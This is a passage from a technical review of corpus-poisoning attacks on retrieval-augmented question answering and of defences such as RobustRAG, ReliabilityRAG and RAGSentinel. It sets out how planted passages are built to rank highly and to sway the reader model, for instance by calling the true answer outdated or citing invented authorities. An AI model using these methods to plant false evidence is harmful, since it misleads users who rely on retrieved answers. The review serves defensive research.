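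As a defence, Pan and colleagues trained a detector that gave each paragraph a trust score, which the system averaged with the reader's confidence. After training on 10,000 examples, the detector raised RoBERTa-large's exact match from 61.3 to 71.9 when there were four false paragraphs. With 500 examples, the improvement was only about 4%. The detector was least accurate on false paragraphs written by people. The researchers note that labelling enough real and false paragraphs to train an effective detector is slow and costly.

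### Passages that rank highly for many questions

An attacker who doesn't know what people will ask has to write passages that rank highly for many different questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised passages against a set of training questions and tested them on other questions. The attack required full access to the retriever. It started from an ordinary 50-token passage and changed one token at a time, using the retriever's gradients (how the score responds to small changes) to estimate which replacement would raise the average score most.

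With a dense retriever, the average score of a passage a over a set of questions Q depends only on the average question vector ē:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)=\bar{e}^{\top}E_P(a)$$

The program therefore moves the passage's vector to raise its score with the average question. This works best when the questions have similar vectors, so Zhong and colleagues grouped the questions by similarity and made one passage for each group.

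The table shows how often at least one of these passages reached the top 20 for new questions from Natural Questions, in a collection of 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues', trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
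| Karpukhin and colleagues', trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |

Contriever, a dense retriever trained on text without labelled questions, was by far the easiest to attack. Further training on real questions cut the success rate of a single planted passage from 84.2% to 0.5%. But when 500 passages were planted, less than 0.02% of the collection, they reached the top 20 results for at least half of the questions with every retriever in the table.

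The passages worked on questions about other subjects, but almost never on other retrievers. Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset. Zhong and colleagues found that Contriever's passages succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a further-trained version of the same model, and never on a different family of retrievers. The program had found strings of tokens that one network places near many questions but another network places elsewhere.

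None of the passages reached BM25's top 20. BM25 has no learned vectors to exploit and scores a passage only on the words it shares with the question. When the researchers optimised passages for BM25 directly, the resulting passages repeated common words, such as "what" 50 times, and the success rate was still zero. Repeating a common word adds little to a BM25 score, so a genuine passage that mentions a rare surname from the question easily outranks a planted one, and a single planted passage can't contain the rare words of hundreds of unrelated questions.

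The success rates in the table measure only retrieval. Most of these passages were gibberish, so a reader would find no answer in them. When the researchers forced each passage to start with a fixed false statement, planting one passage got it into Contriever's top 20 for 11.7% of questions, and planting ten raised this to 59.6%. A person scanning search results might see the statement, but it would rarely change a reader's answer because it would not answer most of the questions.

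### A part for the retriever and a part for the reader

In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker knows the question and chooses a false answer in advance. The planted passage must be retrieved, and it must lead the model reading it to give the false answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank highly, for example, but contain no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text. A language model writes the answer part, which supports the false answer in about 30 words. The attacker then checks that a model reading only this part gives that answer, which took between one and three attempts on average. The retrieval part makes the whole passage similar to the question. An attacker without access to the retriever repeats the question, and one with access can optimise the wording further.

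The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved five passages per question (k = 5). Each collection had between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. The table shows results for the version of the attack without access to the retriever. "Share" is the average share of the five retrieved passages that were planted, and "success" is the attack success rate when the reader is PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023.

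| Planted text | Natural Questions, share | Natural Questions, success | HotpotQA, share | HotpotQA, success | MS MARCO, share | MS MARCO, success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 2% |
| Answer part only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% | 36% | 57% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 91% |

Passages with only the retrieval part filled the top five results but almost never produced the false answer. Passages with only the answer part did surprisingly well, particularly on HotpotQA, where they ranked highly without the retrieval part. On MS MARCO, an average of only 1.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, but the attack still succeeded on 57% of questions.

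With both parts, 96% of the passages given to the reader were false, an average of 4.8 out of five, so in most cases it received no correct passage. The 97% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a reader weighs false passages against true ones. To resist the attack, the reader would usually have had to reject its entire context and answer from parametric knowledge.

The figures also include questions the system got wrong without an attack. It normally answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, 80% of the HotpotQA sample and 83% of the MS MARCO sample. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. When they checked responses by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions was 98% with PaLM 2 and fell from 97% to 92% with GPT-4.

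### Fewer planted passages, or a larger k

Later experiments reused the attack in settings that left room for correct passages among those retrieved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted one passage per question instead of five. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, kept five planted passages but set k to 50. This was the undefended baseline for a filter they were developing. All three studies include results with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-3.5 as the reader, on 100 questions per dataset.

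| Study | Planted | k | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 5 | 5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 67% | 87% | 64% |

Reducing the planted passages from five to one cut the attack's success rate by 34 to 38 percentage points. The single passage was nearly always among the top five retrieved, so the loss came from the reader model, which now also received up to four genuine passages.

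Increasing k from 5 to 50 did not offset the effect of planting five passages instead of one. The five planted passages made up at most a tenth of the 50 that the reader received, yet they succeeded more often than one planted passage among five, which made up a fifth. The proportion of false text is therefore a poor predictor of the answer. Repetition probably helped the attack. Rank probably helped too if the planted passages came first in the prompt, as passages written to match the question usually would.

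The comparison is limited because each study generated its own false passages and chose its own questions. The 2026 figures may also exaggerate the effect at k = 50. Recall at 5 for genuine passages was only 0.18 on the Natural Questions subset that Bin Munir and colleagues used, so there may have been little correct evidence near the top to compete with the false passages.

### Making one passage outweigh several

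Zhang and colleagues first checked how much correct evidence a single planted passage would appear alongside. They retrieved five passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge which ones supported the correct answer. Most questions had fewer than three supporting passages, and only a few had four.

The CorruptRAG attack works without the false passages outnumbering the correct ones. The planted passage mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated and presents the false answer as the current one. This gives the reader a reason to dismiss every passage that contains the correct answer, however many there are. Readers can't simply ignore such claims, because a genuine update would also contradict older passages. One version uses a fixed template. In another, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose, which is meant to make the false claim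 affect related questions as well.

AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), is designed to make the planted passage more complete than the genuine ones. The planted passage covers every element of the question and connects them in a chain of evidence, whereas the correct evidence may be scattered over several passages. It also includes signs of authority suited to the subject.

*ToxicRAG* (September 2026) plants a document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events to explain why it no longer holds, and attributes the new answer to several supposed authorities. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the planted document gives the role to Hugh Grant, who was also in the film, and attributes the change to newly catalogued studio contracts that supposedly corrected an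 old labelling error.

The table shows what Zhang and colleagues found on Natural Questions with one planted passage and k = 5.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed form | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

All three kinds of passage reached the top five for 98% or 99% of questions, so the gap comes almost entirely from their effect on the reader. GPT-4o resisted every attack in the table better than the other three readers, but still gave the false answer to at least 85% of questions under CorruptRAG.

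Zhang and colleagues report similar success rates for CorruptRAG as k, the number of retrieved passages, rose from 5 to 30. They also tested adding extra passages with the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80% in its fixed form and from 95% to 81% in its rewritten form. Extra correct evidence is less effective against CorruptRAG because its passages explain that evidence away, while PoisonedRAG's only assert a false answer.

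### What the 2026 comparison adds

*ToxicRAG* compares all these attacks with one planted document per question and k = 5. The readers were four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each cell gives the lowest and highest success rate among the four.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
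| CorruptRAG, fixed form | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

On Natural Questions, the success rate depended much more on the attack than on the reader model. ToxicRAG's rate varied by only 5 points among the four models, and PoisonedRAG's by 16. The test included none of the largest current models, so it doesn't show whether they would resist better.

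CorruptRAG's fixed form did far worse here than in the 2025 study, where it reached 97% with GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used different readers, retrievers and collections. *ToxicRAG* also counts an attack as successful only if the system did not give the false answer without the planted document, and uses a language model to make that decision. An attack's success rate on one system can't be assumed to hold on another without a new test.

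The MS MARCO results show how an attack can be weak on one condition and strong on the other. If an attack works only through the planted document, its success rate is the product of two rates:

$$\text{success}=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

With PoisonedRAG, a planted document reached the top five for 88% of questions, but the success rate was at most 43%, so the reader gave the false answer in about half of those cases at best. ToxicRAG's documents reached the top five for only 66% of questions, but its success rate was 61% to 63%, so the reader gave the false answer in more than 90% of those cases. These are rough estimates because the retrieval rates count any planted document, including those written for other questions.

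The collections in this comparison were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, then added 100 planted documents. The typical planted document therefore competed with about one correct passage, whereas a search of Wikipedia might return several. The researchers also tested values of k up to 100, which would return almost half of this collection. Nearly all the extra documents would concern other questions, so the test doesn't show how the attack fares against more correct evidence.

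Chance may also explain some of the differences between attacks. In a separate test of four retrievers, the researchers reran ToxicRAG with Llama 3 and the original retriever. Its success rate on Natural Questions was 71%, compared with 88% in the main test under the same stated settings. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 5 to 9 points over AuthChain on this dataset. The ranking of the best attacks is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and a single PoisonedRAG passage is too large to dismiss as chance.

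In the same test, with Llama 3 as the reader, ToxicRAG's success rate varied with the retriever, from 68% to 79% on Natural Questions, from 55% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 54% to 67% on MS MARCO. No retriever was the safest on all three datasets.

### Questions that need several facts

HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A question might ask where a film's director was born, when one article names the director and another gives the birthplace. A single planted passage can state the final answer, while no single genuine passage contains all the facts needed to reach it. AuthChain's design relies partly on this advantage.

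The results are mixed on whether such questions are easier to attack. PoisonedRAG's passages did best on HotpotQA in all three studies that used GPT-3.5. But the answer part ranked highly there even without the retrieval part, so easier retrieval may explain much of the difference. In the *ToxicRAG* comparison, the strongest attacks did worse on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. This may be because the HotpotQA collection had two genuine passages per question, compared with just over one for Natural Questions, and so gave the reader more evidence against the false answer.

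All these systems search once and then answer. A system that searches repeatedly uses the results of one search to word the next, so an attacker can also mislead it by changing what it searches for. Suppose the question asks where a director was born, and a planted passage names the wrong director. The system then searches for that person's birthplace and finds only genuine passages, all of which agree. Its answer is wrong even though those passages are true, and the attacker did not have to displace any passages about the real director's birthplace.

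Repeated searching also gives planted passages more chances to appear. If a passage reaches the top-k with probability p in each of s independent searches, it appears at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^s$$

When Zhong and colleagues planted 50 passages, at least one reached ANCE's top 20 for 34.3% of questions. If a system ran three independent searches, at least one planted passage would appear about 72% of the time. Searches on the same subject are not independent, so the real figure would differ. Later searches could also find the correct evidence, and the single-search success rates above don't show which effect is stronger.

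Some systems also store what they find for later use. Xu and colleagues survey attacks on the memory of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps), in which planted records affect later retrieval, planning and actions. They also describe attacks on graph-based retrieval, in which the attacker tampers with evidence in the network of linked facts that the system searches. Counting planted passages per question makes less sense in these cases, because one false record can influence many later answers.

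### From test collections to live ones

Researchers put the false passages into these collections themselves, and for *ToxicRAG* they submitted nothing to a public search engine. In a live collection, editors might revert a change or a search engine might ignore an unknown site. If only one in ten false pages survived long enough to be indexed, an attacker would have to publish about ten to plant one.

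Public collections are vulnerable to planted passages. *PoisonedRAG* cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Since the attack needs only a few short texts per question, a small number of successful edits could be enough to change an answer.

How a system splits its collection into blocks also affects the number. The standard Wikipedia collection uses 100-word blocks. A PoisonedRAG passage fits easily into one, but ToxicRAG's documents run to about 220 words and would be spread over three. The block with the false answer might then lack the story that explains why the correct one no longer holds. In the *ToxicRAG* experiments, some of the shorter documents were less successful, and limits of 150 to 250 words worked best.

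Copying the question into a passage makes the passage easy to retrieve but also easy to spot. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by breaking false and harmless text into chunks and mixing them. It also replaces some words in the harmless chunks so that the planted documents' vectors lie further apart, which makes the documents harder to recognise as a group. The paper reports high average success against seven defences, with three open models as readers. An attacker who can hide several passages this way has less need to make one passage work on its own.

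## Does comparing many passages protect the answer?

Comparing passages protects an answer when more of the retrieved passages support the truth than the falsehood, and when one attacker is unlikely to tamper with all their sources. For example, someone who changes Obama's birthplace in the article about him may not change it in the article about his mother.

A reader model that receives many passages may not compare them. It may rely on the few that rank highest, or accept a planted passage's claim that the others are out of date. The defences below therefore compare the passages in a separate step, by counting answers or by selecting passages that agree.

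### Searching again with reworded questions

Weller and colleagues look for evidence that the first search missed. Their defence has four steps.

1. A language model (GPT-3 in the main experiments) writes about ten new questions that should have the same answer as the original. For a question about the largest city in Turkey, one of them asks which city there has the most people.
2. The retriever returns 100 passages for each new question. Almost every new question brought in at least 20 passages that the original search had not found, and many brought in 100.
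3. The reader answers the original question from each new set of passages.
4. The system chooses among the answers with a rule called Confidence from Answer Redundancy (CAR). An answer counts as confident if more than five of the retrieved passages contain it. If the answer from the original search is confident, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the confident answers from the new searches.

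The reader answers the original question in step 3 because the new questions can ask for something different. For a question about the year Picasso died, GPT-3 also generated questions about his age at death and the cause. Passages about his age at death may well give the year too, but an age and a year would not match in a vote.

To test the defence, Weller and colleagues replaced every mention of the correct answer in 1 to 100 of the Wikipedia pages behind the original passages. The readers were Fusion-in-Decoder and ATLAS, a 2022 model that combines passages in the same way but trains its retriever and reader together. They counted only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, so every undefended score starts from 100. The table shows exact match after the attack.

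| Reader and dataset | Defence | 1 page | 5 pages | 10 pages | 100 pages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, Natural Questions | None | 50.1 | 17.5 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| | CAR | 63.9 | 29.7 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, TriviaQA | None | 87.0 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 13.8 |
| | CAR | 90.8 | 71.1 | 62.8 | 33.2 |
| ATLAS, Natural Questions | None | 69.4 | 35.9 | 24.3 | 7.8 |
| | CAR | 78.1 | 50.5 | 37.7 | 17.5 |
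| ATLAS, TriviaQA | None | 91.6 | 66.9 | 53.6 | 29.3 |
| | CAR | 95.1 | 77.7 | 68.5 | 47.2 |

The defence helped in every case, by up to 19.4 points, but most of the damage on Natural Questions remained. With ten altered pages, Fusion-in-Decoder still lost more than 80% of its correct answers on that dataset.

The defence's benefit came from its confidence test, since majority voting alone lowered the score. With ATLAS, Natural Questions and one altered page, the system scored 69.4 with no defence. Voting among the answers to the reworded questions scored 55.9 on the original passages and 65.1 on the new ones.

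The extra searches made little difference when the attacker had altered only one page. In that same setting, the CAR rule scored 78.5 when the system reworded the question but kept the original passages, and 78.1 when it also retrieved new ones. New passages helped more once the attacker had altered most of the original evidence. On TriviaQA with 100 altered pages, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 19.2 with the original passages and 33.2 with new ones.

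Some correct answers did not come from comparing passages. Weller and colleagues examined 20 questions that Fusion-in-Decoder still answered correctly with 100 altered pages. In 65% of them, the correct answer appeared in no passage, so the reader must have used parametric knowledge. In the rest, the substitution program had missed another form of the answer, such as "Charleston" for the dance.

CAR counts how often a name appears, whether or not the passage supports it as the answer. A false answer that appears in six of 100 passages therefore passes the test, and the system keeps it without taking a vote.

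### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that limits the effect of any single passage. The reader answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage can affect only one of the answers that the system then combines.

Multiple-choice questions need only a vote. Suppose seven passages lead to answer A and two to answer B. Each passage that an attacker rewrites takes a vote from A and gives it to B. After two rewritten passages, A still wins by 5 to 4. After three, it loses by 4 to 5. If A starts with $v_A$ votes and B with $v_B$, A survives c rewritten passages when

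$$v_A-v_B>2c$$

If the attacker instead plants passages, they push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the result depends on which answer those supported. If they supported A, the count is the same as above. If the two passages for B ranked last, A would still win with four planted passages but lose with five. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify an answer only if its lead among the passages sure to remain is larger than the number of planted passages.

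Free-text answers are harder to count because an exact vote would treat "Honolulu", "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "He was born in Honolulu" as three different answers, even though they agree. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

The keyword variant extracts words and phrases from each answer and counts each one at most once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating a name. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least

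$$\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

answers, where n is the number of passages from which the model gave an answer instead of "I don't know". The model then receives the question and an alphabetical list of the surviving keywords, without any passages. With ten answers, the threshold is two. If one planted passage says "Boston", the word drops out unless another answer also mentions it. Two planted passages would get "Boston" onto the list, which does not show that "Honolulu" came up eight times.

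The decoding variant compares the passages while the model is writing. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities from every passage separately, and the system adds them up. Suppose the nine genuine passages give the first token of "Honolulu" a total of 6.1 and the first token of "Boston" 1.4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one planted passage can raise Boston's total to 2.4 at most, which is still below Honolulu's. For longer texts, the system can also require the top token to lead by a minimum margin. If it doesn't, the system uses the token the model would have written without any passages. This variant needs access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword variant works with any model that returns text.

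### What the guarantee covers

Because one passage has so little influence, Xiang and colleagues can work out every answer that an attacker could cause. For the keyword variant, a program identifies the keywords that an attacker could push over the threshold, has the model answer with every combination of them, and certifies the question only if all the answers are correct. Certified accuracy, the share of questions certified this way, holds whatever the planted passage says, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

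The table gives results for one planted passage among ten, on 100 questions per dataset with passages from Google Search. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news.

| Reader and variant | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, keyword | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
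| Llama-2-7B, keyword | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

Certified accuracy was much higher on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where a simple vote was enough. It reached 71% for Mistral and 69% for Llama 2.

These figures are lower bounds, and real attacks did less damage. When Xiang and colleagues planted a false passage in the style of PoisonedRAG, Mistral without the defence answered 16% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and gave the false answer to 80%. With the keyword variant of the defence, it answered 72% correctly and gave the false answer to 15%.

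Certification requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be untouched, so an operator can use it to estimate how a system would do on a test set, but not to check whether a particular answer to a live question is safe.

### Selecting passages that agree

RobustRAG's final step discards the text of the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text and uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. A model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict one another and gives those passages to the reader together. Passages that produce the answers "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" can belong to the same group, although those answers would split a vote. If two groups are equally large, the system chooses the one with the higher-ranked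 passages, on the assumption that high search rankings are harder to manipulate.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with ten passages. The attacker replaces either the first or the last one with text containing instructions to the model. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false facts.

| Reader and defence | No attack | First passage attacked | Last passage attacked |
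|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, none | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every column, but its guarantee is weaker. If at most a fifth of the passages are false and the contradiction model rarely errs, the chance of selecting a false passage shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows. With only ten passages, two of them false, the proof requires the contradiction model to wrongly report a conflict between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues use is 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores cover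 three labels (contradiction, agreement and neither), so they are not directly comparable to the proof's error rates, but they suggest that the model would meet the 6.25% limit narrowly, if at all.

Two defences from 2026 avoid generating an answer for every passage. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs the question through a small separate model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how each passage changes the model's internal vector. It then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic, and passes on at most half of the passages, those whose remaining vectors are closest to the centre. It uses the geometric median as the centre because a minority of outliers cannot move it far.

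The next table gives their results with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. "Success" is the attack success rate.

| Reader and defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attacked | Success | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, attacked | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, none | 71% | 53% | 40% | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% | 57% | 57% | 30% |
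| Mistral-7B, RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% | 68% | 63% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 78% | 56% | 38% | 76% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% | 55% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% | 61% | 60% | 6% |

RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rates, but not always the highest accuracy under attack. On Natural Questions with Mistral, it answered 63% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for RobustRAG. RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer less often but made more mistakes of other kinds. RobustRAG was sometimes more accurate with the attack than without it. A false passage should not improve accuracy, so gaps of several points in this table may be due to chance.

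Quan and colleagues prove that their filter removes every planted passage if the planted passages' vectors are far enough from the genuine ones, but they do not claim that every planted passage meets this condition. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the method but no access to the small model, the attack's success rate rose only slightly, to at most 11% on HotpotQA in the example they report.

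*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages. With eight passages, there are 56 ways to choose three. PRA-RAG represents each combination as a vector and picks the one closest to more than half of the others. Its guarantee requires most combinations to be free of planted text. With one planted passage among the eight, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also only limits how far planted text can shift the chosen vector. For Mistral on Natural Questions, that limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which allows a large change in meaning.

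The measured results were better than this loose limit suggests. PRA-RAG kept the attack success rate between 0% and 9% across four attacks and six readers, including GPT-5-mini. One of these attacks, CorruptRAG, had largely withstood extra correct passages, but it succeeded on at most 6% of questions against PRA-RAG.

### Facts with only one source

All these defences need correct passages to outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that without that majority, even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone.

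Suppose one of ten passages gives a little-known violinist's birthplace and the others do not mention it. An attacker plants a passage naming a different town. With RobustRAG, only two passages produce an answer, so the threshold falls to 0.4 and both towns reach the final list. With ReliabilityRAG, the two passages form rival groups of one and the higher-ranked passage wins, which may well be the planted one if it closely matches the question. With CAR, the true birthplace cannot pass the test unless more than five passages happen to mention the town.

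Weller and colleagues argue that attackers prefer famous subjects, which appear in many articles. That may be true of political vandals, but it is less convincing for attackers who want to damage a small company or a private individual. Such targets also appear on fewer pages, so an attacker has fewer to outnumber.

### Copied pages

Repetition is strong evidence only if the repeating pages have separate origins. Suppose nine pages give the same fact, and an attacker has a 20% chance of corrupting each one. If the pages are independent, the chance that the attacker controls a majority is

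$$\sum_{i=5}^{9}\binom{9}{i}\,0.2^{i}\,0.8^{9-i}\approx 0.02$$

If all nine copied the fact from one source after the attacker changed that source, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single page. If three sources were each copied three times, the chance is about 10%.

None of the five defences checks whether two passages come from the same source, and CAR counts passages from the same page separately. Weller and colleagues note that altering one Wikipedia article often alters several retrieved passages, so a single edited page could supply much of the apparent agreement. Counting pages instead of passages would fix that, but copies on different websites would still look independent. A language model does not reliably protect against this, since paraphrases alone changed many answers in Naphade's tests.

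### Several planted passages

No comparison can recover the answer when planted passages have pushed out every correct one, as they usually did in the original PoisonedRAG experiments.

The defences weaken even while planted passages are a minority. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls steadily as planted passages are added and reaches zero at five out of ten. RAGSentinel kept attack success below 14% with up to two planted passages out of ten, but at four the false answer became more common than the correct one.

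Retrieving more passages makes it harder for an attacker to reach a majority. When Quan and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 8 to 18, with one planted passage, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 8% to 2%. Xiang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first ten passages, because lower-ranked passages added little relevant information.

Shen and colleagues adapted ReliabilityRAG to 50 passages by drawing 20 samples of two passages each and comparing the resulting answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions held up reasonably well even when an attacker controlled 40% of the passages, while RobustRAG's collapsed. But the attacker in that test controlled the lowest-ranked passages, and the sampling favours high ranks. Under the default weights, each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the top 20 passages account for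 88% of the draws and the bottom 20 for only about 4%. An attacker whose passages rank near the top, as PoisonedRAG's usually do, would have far more influence than the attacker in this test.

### Questions that need passages read together

Answering from each passage separately works badly when no single passage contains the whole answer. If the question is where a film's director was born, the model may output "I don't know" both for the passage that names the director and for the one that gives the director's birthplace. A planted passage that directly states where the film's director was born then supplies the only answer.

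RobustRAG's results on HotpotQA's two-article questions fit this explanation. In tests by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered Mistral's accuracy from 73% to 57% when there was no attack. The attack succeeded on 30% of questions, compared with 11% on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues found no such loss for Mistral, which scored 57% with RobustRAG and 55% without, but Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. Mistral's undefended scores differ by 18 points between the two studies, so their set-ups must differ in ways that affect accuracy, and the size of the loss remains uncertain.

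ReliabilityRAG gives its final passages to the reader together, but it first removes any passage that produced "I don't know" on its own. If the evidence for an answer is split between two passages, ReliabilityRAG could therefore discard both.

RobustRAG can also read passages in groups. Groups of three removed a 7-point loss in accuracy on RealtimeQA, but they turn ten passages into four votes, so one planted passage controls a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth. If a question needs facts from two passages, grouping would help only if both passages fell in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts and defending each part, but they tested only questions that one passage could answer.

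### What the comparison costs

The table shows the work needed for one question, with the number of passages that each study used by default.

| Defence | Searches | Reader calls | Other work |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | None |
| CAR | about 11 | about 11 | One model call to write the new questions |
| RobustRAG, keyword | 1 | 11 | Counting keywords |
| ReliabilityRAG, ten passages | 1 | 11 | Up to 45 comparisons of answers |
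| RAGSentinel | 1 | 1 | 11 runs of a small model |
| PRA-RAG | 1 | 1 | Comparing 56 combinations |

A system using CAR needs the extra searches only when its first answer fails the confidence test. Weller and colleagues found that a single reworded question clearly improved results, though more questions helped further. Vicuna, an open model, wrote the reworded questions about as well as GPT-3.

Ten separate reader calls take less than ten times as long as one call over all ten passages, because each covers one short passage and they can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues measured RobustRAG at 1.2 to 3.7 times the response time of an undefended system. Quan and colleagues measured RobustRAG at about six times on Natural Questions, and RAGSentinel at about twice.

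The loss of accuracy without an attack affects every user, so its importance depends on how common attacks are. If a defence costs a points on ordinary questions and gains b points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of attacked questions is above

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel lowered the score by 7 points without an attack and raised it by 12 under attack, so it would raise the overall score only if more than 37% of questions were attacked. With Mistral, the threshold is 17%. ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by 0.6 points without an attack and raised it by 28.4 when the attack hit the first passage, so its threshold is about 2%, though for a different kind of attack. An operator might still accept a larger loss, since a falsehood an attacker chose can do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

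## Can a system detect false passages or be trained to resist them?

Comparing passages stops working once the false ones outnumber the true ones, so other defences don't rely on it. Some filter passages, looking for traces of an attack in the text or its vectors and removing suspicious passages before the reader model receives them. Others train the reader model or give it worked examples to make it harder to mislead. Others check the passages against the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

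### Filtering out odd text

The simplest filters look for text that no ordinary writer would produce. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words of a passage poorly:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right)$$

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

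A perplexity filter should catch most of the passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised for many questions at once, because they were gibberish. It is much less effective against false passages written by a language model. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of genuine and planted passages overlapped considerably. Some planted passages had unusually high perplexity, but many fell within the normal range, so a cut-off low enough to remove them would also remove genuine text.

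Another test measures the length of a passage's vector. The dot product that a dense retriever uses grows with this length, so a program that optimises one passage for many questions may produce an unusually long vector. The test can miss a passage written for a single question, because that passage's vector can score well just by pointing in the same direction as the question's. It also does not work on retrievers that scale every vector to the same length.

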